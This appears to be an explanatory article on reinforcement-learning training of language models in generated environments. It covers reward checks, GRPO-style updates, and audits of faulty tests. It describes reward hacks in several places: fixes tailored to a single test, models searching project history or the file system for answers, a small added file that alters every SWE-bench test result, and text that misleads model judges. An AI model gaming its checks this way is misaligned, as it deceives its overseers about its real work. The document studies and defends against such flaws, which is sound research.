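# Reward hacking and long-horizon credit assignment in automatically generated training environments

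## How a language model is trained in an environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training makes actions that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to improve the models at work that takes many actions, such as repairing software or filling in a spreadsheet. The model does this work in simulated workplaces, called environments, where an automatic check scores it. People wrote the first environments and checks by hand, but models now write many of them. Two long-standing problems, reward hacking and credit assignment, affect what a model learns from this training.

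An *environment* is the simulated setting in which the model acts. It consists of tools, files and applications, and the rules for how they respond. A *task* is an instruction for the model to carry out in an environment, together with a *reward check*, the program or model that decides the reward for the work. Many researchers call the reward check a "verifier" or a "grader". Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, warn that none of these terms is fully standardized. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. In another, the environment is a copy of Excel and the task is to build a table of revenue by region. An office environment like the Excel copy can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment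 often has only one, because setting up another copy of a program's code takes little work.

### One task from start to finish

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to fix bugs in open-source Python programs, and prints one of the tasks in full. The task concerns DeepChem, a machine-learning library for chemistry that stores large datasets on disk in pieces. A user had noticed that after they replaced a piece with a smaller one, the function that reports the dataset's size still gave the old figure of ten rows, when only nine remained.

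The user's bug report is the instruction. The environment is an isolated copy of DeepChem's code from before the repair, with a command line and tools for opening, searching and editing files. The model starts with only the bug report, but the task's file also contains a *reference solution* and a test. The reference solution is a known correct answer, here a single added line of code. The test builds a dataset of ten rows, removes one, and passes only if the reported size is then nine. It fails on the original code and passes with the reference solution in place.

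An *attempt* (also called a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode") is one complete run at the task, from instruction to reward. It consists of *steps*, each of which is one action, such as a command, with the text the model writes to make it. Golubev and colleagues instructed their model to write some reasoning and then exactly one command at every step. The environment runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses in its next step. In a good attempt at the DeepChem bug, the model might first list the files and search for the function that replaces a piece of a dataset. It then copies the example from the bug report into a short script, runs it, and gets the wrong answer, ten. It opens the faulty file, inserts the missing line, runs the script again, and gets the correct answer, nine. Finally, it deletes the script and gives the command `submit`, which ends the attempt.

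That is fewer than ten steps, but many attempts take far more. Golubev and colleagues capped attempts at 40 steps early in training and at 80 later. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Prime Intellect, reports a cap of 200 steps in its coding environments.

After the model submits, the reward check runs the test. The attempt earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Earlier steps earn nothing. A single reward at the end of an attempt is called an *outcome reward*. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes the training of another coding model, uses only an outcome reward, with nothing added for tidy formatting or partial progress. Golubev and colleagues made one adjustment, a penalty for long attempts that starts after ten steps and grows to a full point at the cap.

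The alternative is a *process reward*, given for individual steps or stages of an attempt. In the DeepChem task, a trainer could give a fraction of a point for a script that reproduces the bug. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to solve mathematics problems, describes training with either one score for the whole solution or a score from a separate model at the end of every reasoning step.

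### From rewards to a changed model

The model being trained is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on everything that has happened so far in the attempt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the model picks tokens partly by chance, two attempts at the same task usually differ, and training depends on those differences.

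Golubev and colleagues had the model make ten attempts at each task. They then compared the attempts with one another, using a variant of a method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt receives an *advantage*, a number for how much better it scored than a baseline. In this group comparison, the baseline is the average of the group:

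advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. If two of the ten attempts pass, and we ignore the length penalty, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and a failing one has an advantage of (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5.

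In the last stage, the training procedure updates the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It makes the tokens of passing attempts more probable and the tokens of failing attempts less probable, with larger changes when the advantage is larger. A limit keeps each update small. In the first stage of the DeepChem model's training, the procedure stopped raising a token's probability once it had risen by 30 percent, and stopped lowering it once it had fallen by 20 percent. The updated model then attempts other tasks, and the cycle repeats. Over more than 100 rounds, the model of Golubev and colleagues went from solving about 20 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, to solving 39 percent.

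Older methods get their baseline from a second network, a "critic", which learns to estimate at each point how well the attempt is likely to turn out. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for omitting the critic. It is usually about as large as the model itself, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token when the only reward arrives at the last one. The group average requires nothing beyond the attempts themselves, but it provides only one number for the whole attempt, not an estimate at each point.

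If all ten attempts fail or all ten pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The weights don't change, and the computation used for the attempts is wasted. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the model has no success to imitate when every attempt fails, and no failure to move away from when every attempt passes. They also prove that the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With *k* passes among *G* attempts, this is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, which is zero at both extremes and largest when half the attempts pass.

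Such wasted groups are common. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* attempts end alike is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, that chance is below 1 percent for a task that the model solves half the time, but 66 percent for a task that it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured success rates of about 215,000 mathematics problems and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would give the model nothing to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), the variant that Golubev and colleagues adopted, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This restores the strength of the update, but the computing used on the discarded groups is still wasted. So a task is worth training on only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails, and several people told Barber and Denain that they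 want a minimum success rate of around 2 or 3 percent.

### Reward hacking

A task designer's intentions affect the update only through the reward, which may not match them. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a computer game in which players are supposed to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of their rivals. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

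The trained program steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

*Reward hacking* is obtaining high reward through behaviour that the task's designers did not intend. It is possible because the reward is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the designers want. In the racing example, the score stood in for racing well. In coding tasks, passing the tests stands in for working code, as Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble from nearly any proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, calls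 a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. When every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. This result shows that a conflict exists somewhere among all possible policies, but how often training runs into one is an empirical question.

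Process rewards are also proxies. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) interpret the targets in the boat race as intermediate rewards that were meant to make the race easier to learn but changed the best strategy from finishing to going in circles.

Unlike a mistake that fails the test, a reward hack earns reward, so training makes it more likely. Suppose that in the DeepChem task the model edits the wrong function. The reported size is still ten, the test fails, and the attempt earns 0. If other attempts in the group passed, training makes those steps less likely. Now suppose that the model leaves the fault where it is and changes the size function to subtract one row whenever someone has replaced a piece of the dataset. The function then reports nine rows, as the test requires, and the attempt earns 1, although anyone who removes two rows will still see a wrong size. Golubev and colleagues told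 their model not to tailor a fix to the particular case in the bug report, but the test uses that case, so a tailored fix earns the same reward as a general one. The reward does not depend on the model's reasons, so a model that subtracted a row out of confusion would receive the same reward and an equally large update.

Some writers use the term "reward hacking" differently. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from gaming a task. Exploiting a faulty reward can take the form of flattery or deception as well as tricks with tests. A model can learn to game a task even when every reward in its training was correct.

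### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is working out how much each step contributed to the final result. A cook might make some forty small decisions while preparing a stew and learn at dinner only that the guests enjoyed it. Browning the meat slowly may have made the stew good, the extra hour on the stove may have made no difference, and the burnt garlic probably did some harm, though not enough to spoil the meal. The cook can also taste the stew along the way and draw on knowledge of cooking, whereas a training procedure with only an outcome reward has to estimate every step's contribution from a single number.

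Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Minsky observed in 1961 that in a game such as chess "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and asked how to distribute the credit among them. He thought that dividing it equally was adequate only where the decisions are largely independent of one another. Pignatelli and colleagues collected half a dozen later definitions and found that all of them address Minsky's question. Researchers agree on the general idea of credit but have not settled on a mathematical definition.

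Group comparison with an outcome reward comes close to the equal shares that Minsky doubted, since every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. In a passing attempt at the DeepChem task, the model might first read three irrelevant files and make a bad edit that it later undoes. With an advantage of +2, the update makes those steps more likely along with the repair. In a failing attempt, the model might find the right function and then ruin the file with a mistake in the last edit, and the update makes the successful search less likely too. The method works as well as it does because such errors partly cancel over many attempts. A step that helps appears more often in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail.

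A model can learn to pass a faulty check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Credit assignment is difficult in long attempts because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of the many steps led to it.

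## How environments and their reward checks are generated automatically

Developers need thousands of tasks, and writing them by hand is slow and expensive. Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at AI developers and the startups that sell them environments. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases of $20,000 for especially complex software work. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

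A task often costs less to buy than to use in training. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap task that teaches the model nothing wastes more money than its low price saved. One founder called maintaining quality at scale "the number one bottleneck". Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just having a language model do it. Automatic generation removes most of the wages but not the need for checking. A researcher at one lab complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning they let a model write the site and barely look at the result.

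### What a generated environment has to get right

A generated environment must meet three requirements. The task must be solvable with the model's tools. The reward check must be correct, with no *false passes* (accepting an attempt that did not do the task) or *false fails* (rejecting an attempt that did). The difficulty must suit the model being trained, so that some of its attempts pass and others fail.

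Testing for one quality may reveal little about the others. If every attempt fails, the task may be hard or impossible, or the check may be rejecting correct work. This is one reason developers want a minimum success rate. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successes is worth keeping only if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. Even a seemingly healthy pass rate, such as 30 percent, may come from the check accepting wrong answers. A reference solution that earns full reward shows that the task is solvable and that the check accepts one correct answer, but not that the check rejects wrong ones.

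The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes many coding projects that run each generated environment and discard any that crash or time out. Other projects also test whether the task is solvable.

### Code repositories

As in the DeepChem example, the history of an open-source program can supply most of what a task needs, namely the old code, a bug report, a repair and a test. In the usual reward check, as Barber and Denain describe it, tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. Validation consists of running the tests on both the old code and the repaired code.

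This recipe needs a repair that comes with both a clear report and good tests, and many repairs have neither. R2E-Gym, a system from 2025, starts instead from commits, the recorded changes in a program's history. A language model writes tests that distinguish the code before the change from the code after it, then writes a bug report to match. The task is solvable because a programmer has already made the change. But the check now depends on tests that a model wrote, which may miss part of the bug or require something that isn't in the report. One researcher warned Barber and Denain that a model may also find the repair by looking up later commits, if the developer has left them in the environment.

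*Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a method that relies less on existing material. A model rewrites a seed task's instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software setup together, so that they stay consistent. The prompt forbids tests of requirements that the instruction does not state. A task enters training only if its reference solution earns full reward. But because the same model writes the solution and the tests, the same misreading of the task can appear in both, and the solution will still pass.

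### Coding problems turned into worlds of tools

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from programming exercises that come with a known solution. A language model splits each solution into small functions and turns them into tools. The model in training has to reach the answer by calling these tools, one at each step, instead of writing a program.

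One exercise is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. CodeGym hides the list and provides three tools. One returns the target and the length of the list, one returns the number at a chosen position, and one submits an answer. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8. The model might look up the third position and find 9, then look up the first two and find 2 and 5, and submit 9. The reward check compares this with the original solution's answer and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

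To validate an environment, the generating model first writes 30 inputs, ranging from easy to extreme. The original solution computes the correct answer for each, and the pipeline drops any input that makes it crash or run too long. The generating model then writes ten programs that try to solve the environment using only its tools. Individual programs are often wrong, but if one of the ten gets every input right, the environment is solvable and the inputs become its tasks. The procedure also catches some errors in the original solution, because a correct program would then give different answers, but it can miss an error that the tools have inherited from the same code.

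Du and colleagues tested difficulty separately by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each task four times, and kept only the tasks it solved once or not at all. They could keep tasks the model never solved because a program had already solved them. They also removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 tool calls or more than 256, and environments with fewer than four tools. The remaining 86,165 tasks, across 13,116 environments, take an average of 44 steps to solve. Buying that many tasks at $200 each would cost $17 million, although CodeGym's tasks are simpler than most that the startups sell.

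Training on these tasks raised the same model's success rate from 30.1 to 81.0 percent in CodeGym environments it had not seen. Its average on six outside tests, which include customer service, household chores in a text world and logic puzzles, rose from 42.3 to 49.6. Without the filters for length and difficulty, that average reached only 46.2, so filtering nearly doubled the gain.

Once models that reason at length had all the information, they sometimes worked out the answer in their own reasoning instead of using the tools. Du and colleagues responded with larger inputs and more intricate tasks, but the reasoning model QwQ-32B still made far fewer tool calls than the reference solutions. The reward check rightly accepted its correct answers, but the reward did not depend on tool use, which the designers wanted to teach.

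### Synthetic websites and applications

A website is harder to generate than a hidden list because its pages, links and stored data must be consistent with each other. Developers still want copies of real websites, since a model in training can't safely place thousands of orders at a real online shop or reset the shop between attempts. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes VeriEnv, a system in which language models clone real websites. Programs can check the result of a task by reading a clone's internal data, without a model to judge it.

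Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often such generation goes wrong. They had a language model generate 500 websites for shops, banks, schools and other organisations, with 6,842 tasks in total. Each website had 15 to 30 pages and a database, and each task had a condition that the stored data had to meet for the task to count as complete. A program then searched for a sequence of actions that would meet each task's condition, and found one for only 48.6 percent of the tasks.

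The average website had 12.4 defects. Some were broken links, such as a link to a checkout page that did not exist. Others were implausible values, such as a price of "TBD", or contradictions, such as a product that cost $49 in the list and $59 on its own page. The most harmful defects, such as an "Add to cart" button that did not respond, made a task impossible. They were less common than implausible values but far more likely to block a task. When Zhang and colleagues put defects back into repaired websites, these also lowered the trained model's success the most.

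The repair procedure works in rounds. Fixed rules check for broken links and invalid data, and four copies of GPT-4 with different instructions look for defects that take some understanding of the page to find. The procedure ranks the defects by severity and by how many pages, tasks and other defects depend on them, then repairs and rechecks only the affected parts. The share of solvable tasks rose to 90.7 percent within three rounds and ended at 94.8 percent, after about 18 minutes per website. With the fixed rules alone, the share reached only 53.2 percent.

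The repair procedure stops when its own search finds a way to complete every task, which partly explains a high score on a similar search. Human completion rates are a more independent measure. People completed 36.9 percent of the tasks on the raw websites and 91.4 percent on the repaired ones.

Zhang and colleagues also used the stored data to give a process reward. They divided each task's final condition into smaller ones. For an order, these might be that the product is in the cart, that the address is valid and that the order exists in the database. *Progress* is the weighted share of these conditions that currently hold, from 0 to 1, and each step earns

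reward = success + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (invalid update) − 0.01

Success is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The third term penalises steps that cause an invalid change in the database, and the last is a small penalty for every step. Because the reward is for the *change* in progress, a model that adds a product to the cart and removes it again gains nothing. The model also can't collect points indefinitely, as the boat in CoastRunners did, because the total reward for progress in an attempt is at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for finishing the task.

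With this reward, the trained model completed 58.7 percent of tasks on repaired websites that it had not seen, compared with 42.6 percent when it was rewarded only for success. The order of results was the same on WebShop, an outside test of online shopping. Training on raw websites gave 29.6 percent, training on repaired websites with an outcome reward gave 37.2 percent, and adding the process reward gave 43.8 percent. The model was very small, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and chose among the actions available on the page. Language models start with much more knowledge of websites, so they may gain less from the extra reward.

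#### Echoverse

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) describes twelve environments that Microsoft built with a team of AI agents under human supervision. Ten are complete applications, including a bank, an email service and EchoStay, a lodging-booking site with 3,700 listings. The other two each drill a single skill in many layouts. One covers choosing dates from a calendar, and the other covers setting search filters.

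People write a few example scenarios, and agents expand them into a specification for an application and a list of claims about what it must do. Builder agents write the application and its database. Verifier agents test the claims by clicking through the running application and reading the database, and fixer agents repair what fails. An application moves to the next stage when at least 95 percent of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

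The agents then write tasks about records in the database. A verifier agent decides whether each task is possible by trying the application and reading its code, so it can tell a hard task from an impossible one. A database query supplies the correct answer, or the change that a correct attempt should make to the database. After an attempt, the reward check compares this reference with the model's answer or with the actual change in the database. A language model judge makes the final comparison, so that "$288" can match $287.62. The judge does not see the attempt or the model's account of it, which prevents a model from passing by claiming a booking that it never made.

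Even so, many faults remained until models attempted the tasks. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests made many bookings impossible, and repairing it raised the share that a model could complete from 48 to 78 percent. In EchoForum, a discussion site, repairs raised the number of successes on one set of 37 tasks from 0 to 36. In EchoChat, a messaging application, the reward check no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could score from 34 to 99 percent. Without the repairs, a developer would have mistaken all these failures for weaknesses of the model.

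Pandya and colleagues trained one model on the first version of EchoStay and another on the repaired version. The first model completed 16.2 percent of its tasks and the second completed 38.5 percent. But each model was scored on its own version's tasks, and the repair had changed the tasks and the reward check as well as the application. Some of the gain may therefore come from a fairer or easier test. Pandya and colleagues argue that the three can't be separated, because an application that can't set the number of guests can't support a task that requires it. That justifies changing the tasks, but testing both models on the repaired version would still have shown how much the training had improved.

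A model with 9 billion parameters learned by imitating 21,009 successful attempts by OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4. Its average success rate across the whole collection rose from 36.5 to 67.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning in five of the applications then raised its score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8 to 68.0 percent. For this stage, Pandya and colleagues had the model attempt every candidate task four times and kept the tasks it solved one to three times. They combined the database check with a second model's judgement of each step, so the result does not show what the database check would achieve alone.

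A task can have all three qualities and still teach little. For each of two real websites, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow environment with short, separate tasks and a deep one with tasks in which early actions affected later choices. On the recipe site Allrecipes, imitation training in the shallow environment lowered the success rate from 80 to 75 percent, while training in the deep one raised it to 85 percent. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shallow training left the rate at 48 percent and deep training raised it to 65 percent. With only a few dozen tasks per site, the small loss on Allrecipes could be due to chance, but the gain on Hugging Face is less likely to be.

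*LegoEnv* (2026) reports a more disappointing result with reinforcement learning. Its reward check passed two basic tests, rewarding the reference solutions and giving no reward to a model that did nothing. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 generated environments raised its success rate from 37.6 percent to between 38.3 and 41.3 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance. The reward during training kept rising after the success rate had levelled off, so the model kept improving on the training environments but not on other tasks. Imitation training on the generated tasks also made two models worse at recognising requests they should decline. Every generated task required at least one change to the data, so the training never rewarded declining.

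### Environments written by the model in training

A fixed set of environments becomes too easy as the model improves. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EvoEnv, in which the model being trained alternates between writing new environments and solving the problems they produce.

An EvoEnv environment is a short Python program that generates problems, computes or stores a correct answer, and scores responses. It poses reasoning problems and has no applications or files to act on. The method relies on problems for which writing the program is easier than solving an instance by hand. For example, a model may be able to write a correct program that finds the shortest route through a network, but still make mistakes when it traces a route in words. Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check. The program can pick a few numbers, mix them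 with others, and set the task of finding a subset with the same total. It can check a response by addition, but finding a correct one may take a long search.

Every new program goes through five mechanical checks. It must have the right parts, run without errors, produce the same problem from the same random seed, and produce different problems from different seeds. Fifth, it must reward the stored answer but not altered or malformed answers. Testing these bad answers can expose some false passes, which testing a reference solution alone cannot do. The model then reviews the program three times, and a single objection keeps it out of training.

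To test an environment's difficulty, the model attempts eight of its problems, and the environment is admitted only if some attempts pass and some fail. The model also earns a reward for writing environments. This reward is highest when the model solves about 30 percent of the problems, and it includes a bonus for environments unlike earlier ones. The reviews do not affect this reward, because Shi and colleagues did not want to train the model to write programs that get good reviews from its own reviewer.

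Over 100 rounds of training, the collection of environments grew from ten handwritten ones to 840 generated ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that already reasoned well, improved its average over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming from 72.4 to 74.8. Training on a fixed set of handwritten environments lowered that average to 69.2, and training on a fixed set of mathematics problems lowered it to 64.8. The gain was modest, but two other models also improved, by 3.9 and 2.2 points. The average training score of one of these two fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the new environments were harder, but its success rate in 50 unseen handwritten environments rose from 72.4 to 80.4 percent.

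*From Trainee to Trainer* tests a more limited form of the idea. The model studies its own failures and then changes the settings of a navigation puzzle for the next stage of training, but it does not write the environment's code. A partly trained version of the model chose better settings than the original model, which suggests that learning to solve the puzzle also helped it identify what it still could not do.

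EvoEnv's weakest point is the correctness of its reward checks. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to look for errors in 79 environments that had passed all five mechanical checks, and it flagged 35 as faulty. Some programs used a quick method that does not always find the best answer, but treated its result as correct. A single review by EvoEnv's own model caught about a third of the faulty environments, and rejecting an environment if any of three reviews objected caught 88 percent. By GPT-5.4's judgement, about one in eleven of the environments that passed the reviews was still faulty.

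The test of difficulty removes environments in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes. Shi and colleagues argue that this filters out the remaining faults, but a quick method that gives the right answer to easy problems and the wrong answer to hard ones will produce a mixture of passes and fails, just as a good environment does. If the pass rate is near 30 percent, the model earns the highest difficulty reward for having written it. Because the check's code no longer changes after admission, the model cannot alter the standard. Shi and colleagues argue that the model therefore cannot game the check, but any false pass that the code allows remains available for as long as the environment is in use.

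## Faulty reward checks and how common they are

EvoEnv's reward checks came from a small model, but auditors have also found many faults in task collections that experts reviewed by hand. The apparent fault rate depends on which kind of error an auditor counts, and the harm the faults do depends on how difficult the task is.

### False passes and false fails

The *false pass rate* is the share of unsuccessful attempts that the reward check accepts, and the *false fail rate* is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Most audits instead report the share of tasks whose check can make such an error.

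In a coding task, an attempt usually has to pass every test, so adding a test can only turn passes into fails. This may remove false passes, but it may also add false fails. Deleting a test does the opposite. Whether an extra test adds false fails depends on what it checks. In the DeepChem task, a second test that removes two rows would catch the tailored repair that always subtracts one, and general repairs would still pass. But a test can fail correct repairs if it requires something that the instruction leaves open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code. The tests import a new function by the name `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

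Sometimes it is unclear whether an attempt did the task. Suppose the instruction asks for a small version of Git, the program that records the history of a project's code, and one attempt produces a version that can overwrite files outside the project's folder. Most programmers would call that a serious fault, but the instruction did not forbid it. A test for this fault would keep a dangerous program from earning reward, but it would also fail a model that did everything it was told.

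One fix is to state in the instruction everything the check requires. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its language model, describes tasks in which the model must reproduce a known security bug by finding an input that crashes a program. Accepting any crash would pass many wrong inputs, because large programs can crash in dozens of places. The earlier benchmark CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. That check rejects correct inputs when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can change the result. Xiaomi's check compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original error report, and the instruction gives both. This makes the instruction match the check, but it also shows the model where to look.

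### Why hard tasks suffer most

Even a low false pass rate matters when honest successes are rare. Let *p* be the chance that the model does the task, and *f* the chance that a failed attempt passes anyway. If the check never rejects correct work, then

honest share of passes = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* at 2 percent, 10,000 attempts give these results on average:

| Honest solve rate (*p*) | Honest passes | False passes | Honest share of passes |
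|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 20% |

False passes hardly change from the second row to the third, while honest passes fall to a tenth of their previous level. The model in the third row passes about 2.5 percent of the time, which would satisfy the minimum success rate of 2 or 3 percent that several people described to Barber and Denain. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would keep this task, although four in five of its passes are false and even an impossible task would have a pass rate of 2 percent.

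False fails lower the honest share further because they remove only honest passes. If the check also rejects half of all correct attempts, the honest share at *p* = 5 percent drops from 72 to 57 percent.

The formula treats *f* as the same for every task, which probably makes hard tasks look better than they are. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on unseen problems in an environment that gave no access to the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. In an environment with a leak, such searches would raise *f* on the tasks where *p* is lowest.

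### Kinds of flaw

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Seven fall into four broader groups: checks that cover too little, answers that the model can access, a workspace that the check shares with the model, and judges that the model can mislead. The eighth, giving the model more permissions than it needs, mainly makes the others easier to exploit.

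A check covers too little when it examines only part of what the instruction asks for. The DeepChem test tries a single case. Other checks only look for a keyword in an answer. Still others confirm that the requested change happened but don't look for damage elsewhere, so they would pass a model that books the right room and deletes another guest's booking. *MiMo-V2.6* describes extra checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases.

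In tasks made from old repairs, the model can often find the answer because the repair is already public. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on mixed tasks, reports that its models recovered answers from the project's history, files left over from building the program, and a second copy of the source code. Code obtained this way may be entirely correct, in which case no additional test would reject it. Only a record of the attempt can show whether the model worked out the repair or copied it.

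Jain's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an agent that reads such records. The agent examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of programming tasks. It classified 63 percent of the successful attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max as retrieving the fix instead of deriving it. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The US standards agency NIST describes a similar experiment by the evaluation company Scale AI. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15 percent.

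When the model's work and the tests share a workspace, the model can affect the check itself. SWE-bench applies the model's repair to an isolated copy of the project, runs the tests in that copy, and accepts the results. It first restores the official test files but doesn't remove other files the model may have added. Wang and colleagues showed that adding one nine-line file could change the reported result of every test. Weak tests affect only their own task, but a flaw like this affects every task that uses the same setup, and automatic generation often reuses one setup for thousands of tasks.

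When a language model acts as judge, text in the submission can influence its verdict. Echoverse reduced this risk by not showing the judge the model's own account of its work, but an answer that the judge has to read can still mislead it. Judges can also be unreliable when nothing is meant to mislead them. Xiaomi decided against using them for its crash-reproduction tasks because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

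### How often coding tests accept a wrong repair

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured the first kind of flaw by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong repairs that might still pass, then running them against each project's own tests. A task counted as hackable if at least one wrong repair passed.

The first sample was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark on which the DeepChem model improved. Rajan dropped one because its reference solution did not work. Nine of the remaining 49 accepted a wrong repair in the first round. Five more did so in two further rounds, in which the attacking model could see why its earlier tries had failed, bringing the total to 14, or 28.5 percent. The model's work cost $6.04. The second sample was 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, the training collection in which a language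 model writes tests for recorded code changes. With one try per task, 16 gave a usable result, and 4 of those, or 25 percent, accepted a wrong repair.

These samples are small, though a later audit of 1,860 command-line tasks is far larger. By the usual formula for a proportion, 14 of 49 is consistent with a true rate of about 18 to 42 percent, and 4 of 16 with about 10 to 50 percent. The SWE-bench tasks also came from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan treats both rates as lower bounds, since a more persistent attacker or a different model would probably find more weak tests. However, running the tests shows only that a repair passes them, and the evidence that it is wrong seems to be largely that the model wrote it to be wrong. Any repair that was correct by accident would inflate the rate.

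The 28.5 percent is the share of tasks in which a model that sets out to fool the tests can do so, so it also doesn't estimate *f*, the share of ordinary incorrect attempts that pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which Rajan cites, comes closer. It strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that 19.7 percent of the repairs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. For a model that passes 60 percent of tasks under the old tests, that would put *f* at about 23 percent, more than ten times the rate in the table above. But some of the new tests may reject correct repairs, which would make the true figure lower.

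To see whether weak tests affect real scores, Rajan compared how well each of 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified did on the 14 hackable tasks and on the other 35. The submissions scored 25.6 points higher on the hackable tasks. Hackable tasks might simply be easier, so Rajan then compared only tasks that human programmers had rated as equally difficult. The gap shrank to 14.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5), and 123 of the 134 submissions scored higher on the hackable tasks.

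That interval looks too narrow. All 134 submissions were scored on the same 49 tasks, so if the 14 hackable ones are easier in a way the human ratings didn't capture, nearly every model would show the same gap. Correcting this would require more tasks rather than more models. Since a coarse control for difficulty removed almost half of the gap, a finer one might remove more. Even if weak tests do explain the rest, the models may have submitted honest but incomplete repairs without trying to exploit the tests.

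### When the repair is faulty too

Rajan next had a model write extra tests for 11 of the faulty tasks. A model judge read each new test and decided whether it would catch the wrong repair. According to its verdicts, the new tests fixed 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had approved. One worked as intended, passing on the reference solution and failing on the wrong repair. The test program could not run another properly, and the other six failed on the reference solution. One of those six was written as if the `escape` function in the web framework Django turned codes into characters, when it does the reverse. Adding that test would have made the task's check reject every correct repair.

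The judge reasoned sensibly about what each test would do if it worked, but missed that many tests did not work. Rajan therefore added an *execution gate*, which runs every new test on the reference solution and discards those that fail. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. Removing failed tests without replacing them left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. Letting the model try again raised the number to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt asking for tests of different properties.

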